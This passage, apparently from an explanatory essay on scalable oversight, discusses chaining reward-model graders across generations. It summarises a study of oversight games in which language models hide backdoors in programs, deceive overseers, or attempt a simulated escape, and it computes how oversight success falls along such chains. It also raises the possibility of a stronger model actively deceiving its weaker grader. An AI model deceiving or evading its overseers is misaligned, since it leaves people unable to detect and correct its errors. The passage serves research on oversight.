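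The paper acknowledges another explanation for that last result. With a stronger student, a larger share of the weak labels may be wrong on the subjects only the student knows, so it may be learning more bad labels there. The experiment can't fully separate this from active deception. Under either explanation, a developer replacing a grader risks getting a new reward model whose errors are concentrated where the old grader can't reveal them.

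### Handing over again and again

A developer could repeat the handover with every generation, using each new grader to label data for the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a related chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to evade it. In one, the opponent hid a backdoor in a program and the overseer had to spot it.

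The researchers gave each model a rating for each role on the chess scale. The chance that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The chain works only if the overseer wins at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as either overseer or opponent. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds about 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together, so adding the intermediate model lowers the chance of success.

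If the game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, a single step succeeds 36% of the time. Adding an intermediate model creates two steps that each succeed 64% of the time, which raises the overall success rate to 41%. With four steps, the overall rate falls to 33%. Small steps therefore help only if checking is easier than evading, and even then, too many steps add too much risk.

Engels and colleagues estimated that an overseer facing an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting hidden backdoors and 9.4% in preventing a simulated escape by an AI system. The rates fell further for even stronger opponents.

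These games are played between finished models, with no training on the overseer's labels, so they don't measure how much a reward model would improve on its predecessor. They also assume an opponent that is trying to win, whereas many of a grader's errors are ordinary mistakes. But errors could accumulate across handovers in a similar way. If each reward model learns only from the previous one, a preference for long answers that the second model picks up from the first will also affect the labels used to train the third. New correct labels at each generation would give the developer a chance to remove that preference.
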